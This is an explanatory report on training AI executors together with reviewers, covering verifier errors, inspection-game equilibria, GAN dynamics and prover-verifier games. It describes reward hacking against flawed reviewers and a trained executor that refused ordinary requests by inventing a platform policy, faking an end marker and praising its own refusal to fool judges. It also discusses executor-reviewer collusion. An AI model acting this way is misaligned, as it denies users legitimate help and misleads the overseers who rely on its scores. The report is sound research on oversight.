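# Training AI Executors and AI Reviewers Together: When Review Gets Stronger and When It Breaks Down

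## Executors, reviewers and what changes when both are trained

Much of modern AI training involves an executor and a reviewer. The executor does a task, such as writing a program or answering a question. The reviewer decides whether the work passes, and a training procedure then changes the executor so that its later work passes more often. In recent research the executor is usually a language model, which papers call the generator, prover, solver or policy. The reviewer can be a program that runs tests, a trained classifier (a verifier or discriminator) or a judge (a model or person that reads the work and gives a verdict). Some judges get help from a critic, a model that argues against the work but does not give a verdict.

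Developers usually freeze the reviewer, keeping its weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour) the same while the executor changes. In joint training, they update the executor and at least part of the reviewing side, either at once or in turns. They hope for an arms race in which each side's improvement forces the other to improve. Whether one develops depends on what each side is rewarded for and on whether the verdicts have an anchor, which is anything that ties them to the truth and that neither side can change. Ground-truth labels can serve as an anchor. These are labels of correctness that come from outside both sides, such as a known answer or a passed test. A frozen judge can also serve as an anchor, but how well it does so depends on how accurately it judges.

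### Learning from verdicts

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that outputs with a high reward become more frequent. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the executor first produces several answers to one prompt. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used eight answers per prompt, which a judge model scored from 0 to 9. The trainer then compares each score rᵢ with the rest of its group:

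advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Correctness affects the formula only through the score. If all the answers in a group receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the executor learns nothing from that prompt.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out what this blindness leads to when the reviewer is fixed and imperfect. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check supplies the score.) They assume a reviewer that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones. The expected reward is then p = p_G + p_H, where p_G is the probability of a correct answer and p_H the probability of an incorrect answer that passes. Training raises the sum and is indifferent to the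 split. With q for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, correctness falls whenever

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

that is, whenever the drift towards wrong answers among the accepted ones costs more than the general rise in acceptance brings in. One of the forces behind that drift grows with q itself, so reward hacking (raising the reward by exploiting the reviewer's errors instead of doing the task better) can feed on its own success.

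Moya and colleagues gave a small language model the task of replacing a string of digits according to rules, with a reviewer that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning but the correct last two digits, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of training, the reviewer accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Earlier fine-tuning had already taught the model some of these wrong answers, which made this failure more likely, so the results show how severe the failure can become but don't measure how often it starts.

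The training log would not have revealed this either. Moya and colleagues proved that a complete record of prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients has the same statistical distribution whether the accepted answers are all correct or partly wrong, because training never checks them against the truth. Correctness labels therefore have to come from another source. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers against the truth and used the results to discourage errors, 95.2% of test answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised that to 97.2%.

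### What goes wrong with a frozen reviewer

The reviewer in the digit task has an obvious flaw. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewer flaws closer to those that developers introduce by accident. Its task uses access policies, which are rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and past violations. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute exactly which features account for each decision. A 4-billion-parameter language model had to explain decisions by naming those features, and the true reward scored how precisely and completely it named them.

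One degraded reviewer checked only whether the named features were sufficient to determine the decision. This test is standard in research on explanations, but naming irrelevant features never lowers the score. After 150 training steps, the reviewer's score was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, one explanation listed eight features when three determined the decision. Two control runs from the same starting point, trained on the exact reward, averaged 0.871, so the model could have learned the task.

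Another flawed reviewer checked only for the right word, "allow" or "block". It gave nearly every answer full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps carried no learning signal and the true reward drifted to 0.714. A language model used as judge did no measurable harm in the one run that tested it (true reward 0.865). It had flaws too, but it preferred the worse explanation in only 9% of the pairs that Arunkumar and colleagues audited, and a group-relative trainer depends mostly on the ranking. The sufficiency test's effect looks dependable in direction but not in size. The test lowered the executor's true reward in all ten runs of their replication, which used different software, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with the headline 0.218 in the original runs.

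Experiments by Liu and colleagues provide evidence against the idea that a good enough judge can stay frozen. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as a stand-in for the truth, trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, froze them, and trained executors on their verdicts. When the judges gave a score straight away, the executors mostly reached the judges' top mark of 9 while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Judges that learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, since the executors' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too.

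When the researchers read the outputs, they found that an executor built on Llama-3.1-8B was refusing ordinary requests. It cited a platform policy invented to fit the request, inserted a marker suggesting that the response was over, and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal. The pattern held across the 100 outputs they inspected, and rewriting the instructions to gpt-oss-120b did not stop it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. With GPT-4.1 judging the creative-writing half of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, this executor scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Newer judges may well detect this trick. But agreement between two AI judges does not establish that a response is good, because the same trick can work on both, as it did here.

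### A worked example

If the executor finds weaknesses in a fixed reviewer, the obvious remedy is to keep training the reviewer. Training then becomes a game, in which the best behaviour for each side depends on what the other does. Here, saying that a side "earns" or "gains" something by a behaviour means only that the training signal makes that behaviour locally more probable, which is how *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentivized".

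The following numbers are invented for illustration. The executor gets 1 if the reviewer accepts its work. It loses 0.4 for doing the work properly and nothing for faking it. The reviewer gets 1 for a correct verdict. It can check the work, which always reveals the truth but lowers its payoff by 0.2, or accept without checking. Each cell gives the executor's payoff, then the reviewer's.

| | Reviewer checks | Reviewer accepts unchecked |
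|---|---|---|
| Executor does real work | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 1 |
| Executor fakes | 0, 0.8 | 1, 0 |

If the reviewer always checks, faking earns the executor nothing, so it does real work. Once all the work is real, checking only loses the reviewer 0.2, so it stops. Without checks, the executor earns 1 by faking and 0.6 by doing real work, so it fakes. Once all the work is fake, the reviewer earns 0.8 by checking and 0 by not checking, so it checks again. Because the best responses cycle, no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

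An equilibrium exists if both sides randomise. Let c be the share of work that the reviewer checks and w the share that is real. Faking earns 1 − c on average and real work earns 0.6, so the executor is indifferent at c = 0.4. Checking earns 0.8 and accepting unchecked work earns w on average, so the reviewer is indifferent at w = 0.8. At this equilibrium, 80% of the work is real, the reviewer checks 40% of all work, and fake work that passes makes up 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the total.

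Game theorists have long studied this structure as the inspection game, with applications to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. The share of real work depends only on the reviewer's payoffs, and the rate of checking depends only on the executor's. Suppose the executor now loses 1 whenever a check exposes a fake. Faking then earns 1 − 2c, so the executor is indifferent at c = 0.2. The share of real work is still 80%, but the reviewer checks half as often, and the fake work that passes rises from 12% to 16%. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, similarly concluded that under a wide range of conditions heavier penalties reduce enforcement and leave crime at equilibrium unchanged, so a government that wants less crime has to change the payoffs of the police. In the example, halving the cost of a check raises the share of real work to 90%. But Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding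 policemen increases crime*, analysed a variant in which the inspector moves first and found that stronger incentives to enforce the law increased violations.

Agarwal and colleagues carried the inspection game over to a solver and an auditor that both learn. Their equilibrium has the form

share of good work = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

rate of auditing = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

Here r_catch is the auditor's reward for catching bad work, r_audit is the amount each audit subtracts from its reward, and r_fp is the penalty for a false alarm. Ω is what the solver gains by misbehaving, and r_A − r_M is how much an audit changes the gap between the solver's rewards for good and bad work. Setting r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.2, r_fp = 0, Ω = 0.4 and r_A − r_M = 1 gives the 80% and 40% of the example. They also point out that this equilibrium is not in general a stable attractor, so two models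 that learn step by step need not settle there.

In one experiment, changing the rewards during training reduced wrong programs far more than keeping them fixed. Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model took turns in training. The solver wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor wrote a test meant to expose a bug or abstained, with the benchmark's own tests as ground truth. At the start, 61.9% of the solver's outputs were wrong programs. Training the solver alone left the figure at 62.2%, and training it with an auditor under two fixed reward schemes barely lowered it (60.8% and 59.8%). With a controller that chose among eight reward schemes as training went on, it fell to 28.6%. Each method was run only once, and part of the improvement came from the solver abstaining more often. On a separate benchmark, the adaptively trained solver produced fewer wrong programs than one trained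 under a fixed correct-or-incorrect reward, but it abstained much more and solved fewer problems overall.

### Who commits first

A Nash equilibrium treats the players as choosing at the same time. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, knowing that the other will respond in its own best interest. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) applies this to an inspector who announces a strategy and is bound by it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that an inspector with a limited number of inspections does better by committing to the same inspection rates as in the mixed equilibrium than by not committing, because the other side then acts legally as long as inspections remain.

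In the example, if the reviewer is committed to checking slightly more than 40% of the work, the executor always does better by producing real work. Fakes disappear, and the reviewer's own payoff rises from 0.8 to about 0.92. But a reviewer in training cannot commit itself to that rate, because once all the work is real, each update favours less checking. Someone outside the game has to fix the rate, much as Moya and colleagues did with the share of answers they audited. If the executor commits first instead, it can choose to make slightly more than 80% of its work real. Checking is then no longer worthwhile for the reviewer, so all the remaining fakes, almost 20% of the work, pass.

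Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that the executor is the natural leader when developers retrain the reviewer on the executor's outputs. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the reviewer is a reward model fitted to human preferences. The executor's outputs determine what data the reward model sees next, but standard training ignores that influence. The executor then exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on those outputs can reinforce them. Unlike in the example, the executor's leadership need not be harmful here, because the reward model is refitted to real preferences. An executor that took the refitting into account would avoid outputs whose scores were due for correction. Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with an added term that accounts for the refitting.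 Another model, acting as judge, preferred its answers to those of the standard method in 63% of decided comparisons when the term could draw on the true preferences, and in 55% when it had to estimate them. Retraining the reviewer is therefore not enough by itself, and alignment collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences.

### How joint training can turn out

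Developers want training to improve review. In the example, that means making checks more accurate or lowering their cost. If the cost of a check falls from 0.2 to 0.05, real work rises to 95% and the fakes that pass fall to 3%.

With the original payoffs, training may instead cycle through best responses and never settle. Generative adversarial networks, an older form of joint training, can cycle this way under gradient updates. Average performance over a full cycle can look respectable, but developers deploy one saved version of each model, and the saved reviewer may be one that has just stopped checking.

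One-sided exploitation begins when the reviewer can't catch enough fakes. Suppose a check exposes only 30% of them. Faking then earns the executor 0.7 even if the reviewer always checks, which is more than the 0.6 it earns for real work, so the executor always fakes. The reviewer always checks, because checking still earns it 0.1 rather than nothing, but 70% of the fakes pass. The cycle of faking and checking returns only when checks catch more than 40% of fakes. A frozen reviewer with a blind spot the executor can reach stays below such a threshold, as the sufficiency test of Arunkumar and colleagues did.

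Changing only the reviewer's reward is enough to produce collusion. Suppose the reviewer receives 1 for accepting, whether the work is real or fake. Checking can then only lower its payoff, so it never checks, and all the work is fake. The work nevertheless looks flawless if judged by the verdicts alone. Each player receives 1, for a total of 2 compared with 1.4 in the mixed equilibrium, and neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. This requires no communication between them and no intention to cheat. The same danger arises whenever both players share a payoff that depends on acceptance rather than on whether the work is real, and real training runs have produced versions of it.

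The opposite arrangement is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. It rules out collusion but does not by itself make verdicts informative. If the rules of the example also let the reviewer reject without checking, a reviewer whose payoff is the executor's with the sign reversed does best to reject everything, including correct work. With this option, uninformative play can arise even under the original reward for correct verdicts. If the reviewer rejects everything, real work only lowers the executor's payoff by 0.4, so the executor fakes it. If all the work is fake, rejecting everything is always correct and does not reduce the reviewer's payoff. This is a Nash equilibrium, in addition to the mixed one. The reviewer's measured accuracy is 100%, but its verdicts carry no information about any particular piece of work.

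Failure to learn can look the same from outside but has a different cause. An executor that cannot yet do the task may face a reviewer that checks everything. Real work would be rewarded, so the incentives are sound. But every sampled answer is fake and gets rejected, so every advantage in the GRPO formula is zero. A reviewer that passes everything has the same effect, as in the 137 silent steps of the access-policy experiment. Better incentives do not help here. The executor needs easier tasks, a better starting point or a finer-grained score, so that some answers in a group earn more than others.

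## Generative adversarial networks: a generator and its checker trained together

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into artificial data, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives a mixture of real data and the generator's output, and estimates the probability that each item is real. In this report's terms, the generator is the executor and the discriminator is the reviewer. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Because GANs are older and simpler than joint training with language models, researchers have worked out mathematically why their training succeeds or fails. Since 2025, several groups have applied the idea to language models, where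 many of the same failures have reappeared.

### The objective and its equilibrium

Write D(x) for the discriminator's estimate that item x is real. Both networks train on a single quantity:

V = average of log D(x) over real data + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated data

Training changes the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. The real data are the anchor.

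Suppose the generator stays fixed for a moment. If x occurs with density p_data(x) in the real data and p_g(x) in the generated data, its contribution to V is p_data log D + p_g log(1 − D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

A picture that is three times as common among real data as among generated data therefore gets a score of 0.75. Substituting D* into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The generator does best by reproducing the real distribution exactly, at which point D* is 1/2 for every item and V is −log 4, about −1.39.

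A discriminator that outputs 1/2 for every input is useless as a reviewer because its output doesn't distinguish real data from generated data. This is harmless only when the generator matches the real data, so that there is no difference to detect. A discriminator too weak to detect an existing difference would also output 1/2, so that output is not itself evidence that training has succeeded.

The formula also shows that a discriminator's score compares the real data with what the generator currently makes, so it does not measure quality. A picture that scores 0.75 will score 0.25 if the generator starts producing that kind of picture nine times as often, even though the picture has not changed.

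Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to that of the real data if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum after each small change in the generator's distribution. Real training does not meet these conditions. In their experiments, the discriminator took one gradient step for each generator step.

### Why training can circle the equilibrium

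A game with two numbers shows what can go wrong. One player controls x and minimises the product xy, while the other controls y and maximises it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the new values are x − ηy and y + ηx. Squaring and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

new squared distance from equilibrium = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), whatever the starting point. With η = 0.1 the factor is only 1.005, but after 100 steps the distance is about 1.64 times its starting value. A smaller η slows the growth but doesn't stop it. With infinitely small steps the players would move around a circle, but a step of finite size follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle.

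If the players take turns, with the second responding to the first's new value, their distance from the equilibrium no longer keeps growing. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant, so with η = 0.1 the distance stays within about 5% of its starting value. But the players still circle the equilibrium without converging to it. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves a conservation law for a wide class of zero-sum games, of which this is a special case.

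Convergence needs something that acts like friction. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) provides it by changing momentum, which normally adds part of the previous step to the current one. The paper subtracts that part instead, and proves that players who take turns then converge in games of this kind, while players who move simultaneously still diverge. Another option is to average all the positions along the way, since the players circle the equilibrium. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) analyses an algorithm that returns such an average. Averaging helps less with neural networks, because a network made by averaging the weights of two others may not behave like either of them.

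### The Dirac-GAN and two remedies

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a small GAN that behaves in nearly the same way as the xy game. In their Dirac-GAN, every real data point is the number 0, the generator always outputs one number θ, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ. The discriminator gives larger numbers a higher score for being real when ψ is positive and a lower score when ψ is negative.

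Suppose θ starts above 0. The discriminator learns a negative slope, which drives θ down towards 0. The slope keeps getting steeper while θ is above 0, so it is steepest when θ reaches 0 and the generator's output is correct. It therefore pushes θ past 0, and the slope has to reverse before θ can return. Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous steps always move away from the equilibrium, and found in simulations that alternating steps settle into stable cycles. A generator that starts at exactly 0 can also be pushed away, because nothing in the objective drives the discriminator's slope to zero. A discriminator saved mid-cycle can have a steep slope in the wrong direction and score bad outputs above good ones.

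Their remedy is a gradient penalty, which lowers the discriminator's payoff when its score changes sharply around the real data. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is (γ/2)ψ², where γ sets its strength, and it pulls the slope back to zero. Near the equilibrium, the behaviour of training depends on two numbers (the eigenvalues of the linearised dynamics):

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

Here f′(0) depends on the loss function and is 1/2 for the original GAN. Without a penalty, both numbers are purely imaginary, so training rotates around the equilibrium without moving closer to it. Any positive γ gives them a negative real part, so training converges if it starts close enough and the learning rate is small enough. For the original GAN, the rotation disappears at γ = 1. Mescheder and colleagues extended the local result to more general GANs, assuming the generator can reproduce the real data. They found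 that training failed quickly without a penalty and was stable with one, both on images from all 1,000 ImageNet categories and on 1024 × 1024 pixel images of faces.

Unequal learning rates are less dependable. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) gives the two networks separate learning rates, so that the discriminator can settle before the generator has moved far, and proves convergence to a local Nash equilibrium under certain assumptions. One assumption, that the best discriminator changes smoothly as the generator changes, does not hold in the Dirac-GAN, and Mescheder and colleagues found that unequal rates did not help there. WGAN-GP, a popular penalty that holds the discriminator's gradient near 1 instead of 0, also fails on the Dirac-GAN but has worked well on real images, so failure on the toy problem does not rule a method out in practice.

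### Mode collapse, overly strong discriminators and missing equilibria

Cycling can happen even when the two networks are well matched, but other failures begin when one gets ahead of the other. If the generator trains for too long against the same discriminator, it may produce the same few outputs whatever noise it receives, a failure researchers now call mode collapse. The discriminator scores each item separately, so a fixed discriminator does not reward variety. If it happens to give pictures of the digit 7 the highest score, the generator's best response is to draw only 7s. The discriminator then learns to score 7s lower because so many of them are generated, and the generator may move on to another digit.

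A very accurate reviewer can be a poor trainer. When a discriminator separates real from generated data almost perfectly, its output, D, is close to 0 for everything the generator makes, and small improvements barely change it. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports an experiment that held a generator fixed and trained a discriminator from scratch. After 4,000 steps, the gradient that would have reached the generator had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed a partial fix, which is to train the generator to maximise log D instead of minimising log(1 − D). When D is 0.01, the gradient with respect to the discriminator's raw score is 0.99 under the new objective and 0.01 under the old one. But the 2017 analysis shows that this change replaces vanishing gradients with very unstable ones.

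Some GANs have no Nash equilibrium. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) studied generators that cannot match the real data, which is the usual case because developers restrict them. In one example, the real data follow a bell curve that is wider than any the generator can produce. The closest match is the widest available curve with the correct centre, but the best discriminator against it rates numbers far from the centre as more likely to be real. The generator can then gain by moving its curve to one side, even though this makes the match worse. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that no Nash equilibrium exists in this case for several common types of GAN, although other restricted generators do have one. They argue that a Stackelberg game in which the generator moves first is a better model of GANs. The order of play also matters in games between a prover and a verifier.

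They also tested what happens to real GANs when the discriminator stops learning. They trained three standard types on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminators and trained the generators for up to 10,000 more steps. In all six cases, the generator's loss fell rapidly while its pictures lost all their quality. The discriminators had guided their generators to good pictures but were reliable only while they kept learning. This result supports joint training over a frozen reviewer, and it means that a discriminator taken from a successful GAN cannot be expected to work as a reviewer on its own.

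### Language models that imitate experts

A GAN's generator normally learns from gradients that pass back through the discriminator. A language model outputs discrete words, which block those gradients, so researchers use the discriminator's output as a reward for reinforcement learning. Expert answers replace the real images.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used this approach to teach models to reason without any check of correctness. In their method, RARO, a single language model plays both roles with the same weights. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the "critic", which gives the verdict itself and so acts as a judge, it sees the policy's answer beside an expert's and picks the expert's or declares a tie. On mathematical tasks the rewards were:

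| Verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The tie option addresses the problem that a GAN's verdicts become random at equilibrium. If the two answers are equally good, a forced choice gives the policy a random 0 or 1, which is useless as a training signal. With these rewards, the critic scores higher on average by declaring a tie whenever its chance of picking the expert's answer is below 55%. In a normal run, it came to declare ties in about 70% of cases.

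Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. DeepMath contains general mathematics problems. For poetry, the expert examples were about 40,000 published poems written by people. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for poetry, where it gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one.

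| Task and model size | Untrained | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

The critic also became useful for choosing among the model's own answers without an expert answer for comparison. When it used a knockout tournament to choose from 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, the 7B model's accuracy rose to 68.4%. Under the same test-time settings, the untrained model's accuracy rose only from 44.2% to 50.8%. This is some evidence that joint training improved review as well as answers, although the trained policy also gave the critic better answers to choose from.

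The method worked only with several stabilising measures. Half of the critic's training examples came from a replay buffer, a store of all the policy's past answers. Without it, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic ended up declaring every case a tie. Accuracy on DeepMath with the 1.5B model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the level of simple imitation of the expert answers. A critic that did not reason before its verdict also declared only ties, and accuracy was 35.9%. The tie rewards make this degenerate equilibrium possible because a tie gives the two roles a total reward of 1.15, while any other verdict gives them 1. The critic gets a higher reward by leaving this equilibrium only if it can identify the expert answer more than 55% of the time.

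Removing the tie option or using separate models for the two roles lowered accuracy less (to 38.6% and 39.4%), and each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so these differences could be due to chance. Judging answers one at a time instead of in pairs lowered accuracy to 36.9% and made the policy's reward much noisier. But pairwise comparison does not prevent cycling by itself. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that a Dirac-GAN with a pairwise loss cycles just as the original does unless it has a penalty. On poetry, the rewards of both roles oscillated even with all the measures in place.

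Later methods use similar safeguards. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter student against a discriminator that learned to distinguish its answers from those of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. The student's scores from an automatic judge became comparable to the teacher's. *SODA* (2026) notes that this method needs a warm-up, in which the student first imitates the teacher's answers and the discriminator trains separately. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the discriminator's reward depends on which student answers it trains against, as the formula for D* implies, and steadies the reward by keeping some comparisons in use. *rePIRL* (2026) also reports instability and reduces it by correcting the model's failed reasoning and adding the corrections to the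 expert examples. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that finer-grained rewards, given for individual tokens, led to mode collapse.

### Looking right and being right

Expert answers are a strong reference point because they stay the same throughout training, and a discriminator that accepts everything loses reward, so the two models cannot settle into ignoring them. But the discriminator is rewarded for identifying where an answer came from, which is only indirectly related to whether it is correct. If the experts share a mistake, imitating it raises the policy's reward. If the policy finds a better answer than the expert's, RARO still rewards the critic for picking the expert's. This matters little in image generation, where the goal is to look like a real photograph, but in mathematics a wrong proof can look very much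 like a correct one.

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as the executor alongside a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator, which split the executor's reasoning into slices of roughly 320 tokens and marked each as sound or unsound. The executor's reward was the share of slices marked sound, plus 1 if the final answer was correct. The discriminator earned reward for telling the executor's slices from reference reasoning and, at half the weight, for verdicts that agreed with the correctness of the final answer. That agreement is an imperfect measure of whether a verdict is right, because sound steps can precede a wrong answer.

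They also compared joint training directly with a frozen reviewer. The scores are for AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.0 |
| Reward for correct final answers only | 56.3 |
| The same, plus a frozen discriminator | 58.6 |
| Trained discriminator, rewarded for agreement with correctness | 59.4 |
| Trained discriminator, rewarded for spotting the executor's slices | 60.2 |
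| Trained discriminator, both rewards | 61.3 |

Joint training thus added 2.7 points over the frozen discriminator, and 2.3 points on the 2025 competition. Both results favor joint training, but AIME has only 30 questions a year, so each gain is less than one question. The frozen discriminator had already learned from verdicts by OpenAI's o4-mini, so it is a fairer comparison than an untrained one.

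In another experiment, Liu, Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator to distinguish the reasoning of Google's Gemini from that of DeepSeek, then used it to train the executor, which never saw Gemini's reasoning. Human experts could tell the executor's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before this training and 55.9% afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. The discriminator's reward was enough to teach the executor to write like Gemini, and the same reward could teach an executor to write like a careful mathematician without making its mathematics more careful.

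One way to limit this is to restrict what the discriminator can see. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) limits it to named properties of a response, so that people can inspect what it rewards. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead uses a verifier to judge correctness and a discriminator to judge resemblance to human work. The discriminator's score counts only if the answer passes the verifier, so resemblance cannot substitute for correctness. The discriminator also trains only on answers that pass, so it cannot earn its reward by spotting obvious errors. This method requires a verifier, whereas RARO was designed to work without one.

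## Prover-verifier games: which rules of play lead to honest proofs

In a prover-verifier game, the reviewer, or verifier, learns to tell whether a claim is true, whereas a GAN's discriminator learns to tell where an answer came from. The executor, or prover, helps by sending a message in support of the claim, but the verifier has no reason to trust the prover. The verifier reads the message and decides whether to accept the claim. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for neural networks and worked out which versions of it reward honest proofs. Whether a version does so depends on the rewards and on which player commits to a strategy first.

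Prover-verifier games come from interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. For example, a prover might claim that some of the numbers in a long list add up to exactly 1,000. Finding those numbers can require an enormous search, but once the prover names them, the verifier only has to add them up. This protocol is complete, because some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim. It is also sound, because if the claim is false, no prover can name numbers that pass the check.

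### One claim, two losses

Each problem has an input x and a correct answer y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The prover sees x and sends a message z. The verifier sees z and as much of x as its design allows, then gives the probability of each answer. Training lowers these losses:

verifier's loss = average of −log p(y | x, z)

prover's loss = average of −log p(1 | x, z)

Ground-truth labels tie training to the correct answer through the verifier's loss. The prover's loss depends only on the probability the verifier assigns to "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct.

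When the claim is true, the two players have identical losses. If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, each player's loss is 0.105, and both gain from a more convincing proof. When the claim is false, the same 0.9 still gives the prover a loss of 0.105 but gives the verifier a loss of 2.303, so the players compete. The game is therefore neither zero-sum nor fully cooperative. The verifier gains nothing by accepting everything, which a shared reward for acceptance would encourage, or by rejecting everything, which would be encouraged if its payoff were the prover's with the sign reversed.

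The verifier also has to be too weak to answer alone, because otherwise it could ignore the prover. A developer can arrange this by giving it a smaller network, letting it see only part of the input, or choosing problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

### Eight orders of play

Anil and colleagues treat training as a game in which each player picks a strategy, meaning its weights. A player can pick before, after or at the same time as its opponent, and before or after the particular problem appears, which makes eight orders of play. In the table, an honest protocol is one that is complete and sound. The equilibria are Nash when the players choose simultaneously and Stackelberg otherwise.

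| Order of play | Is every honest protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium an honest protocol? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players together, then problem | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
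| Problem, then both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier picks its strategy after the problem is known. Either "always yes" or "always no" is correct for that one problem, so the verifier can reach zero loss without reading the message. It then hasn't learned how to check a message, and its strategy may be wrong on the next problem.

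A small example from the proofs of Anil and colleagues shows the other two failures. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer equals the input. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can honestly send the input or always send 2. The verifier can say yes only when the message is 1, always say no, always say yes, or mix these rules.

If the prover commits first and chooses to send the input, the verifier learns to trust the message completely. The prover then does well when the input is 1, but its loss is infinite when the input is 0, because the verifier gives yes a probability of zero. Keeping the verifier's probabilities between 1% and 99% makes the prover's loss finite, but it still averages 2.31. The prover does better by committing to always send 2, which reveals nothing about the input. The best the verifier can do then is answer 1/2, and each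 player's loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

The same holds for messages that reveal only part of the truth. Against a verifier that interprets every message correctly, the average probability of yes equals the share of true claims, here 1/2, whatever the prover sends. The prover can only change how far the probabilities spread around that average. If its messages lead the verifier to assign 0.9 half of the time and 0.1 the other half, the prover's average loss is 1.20. The logarithmic loss rises more when the probability drops than it falls when the probability increases by the same amount, so any spread raises the prover's average loss. Anil and colleagues named this failure "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people can no longer tell what is true.

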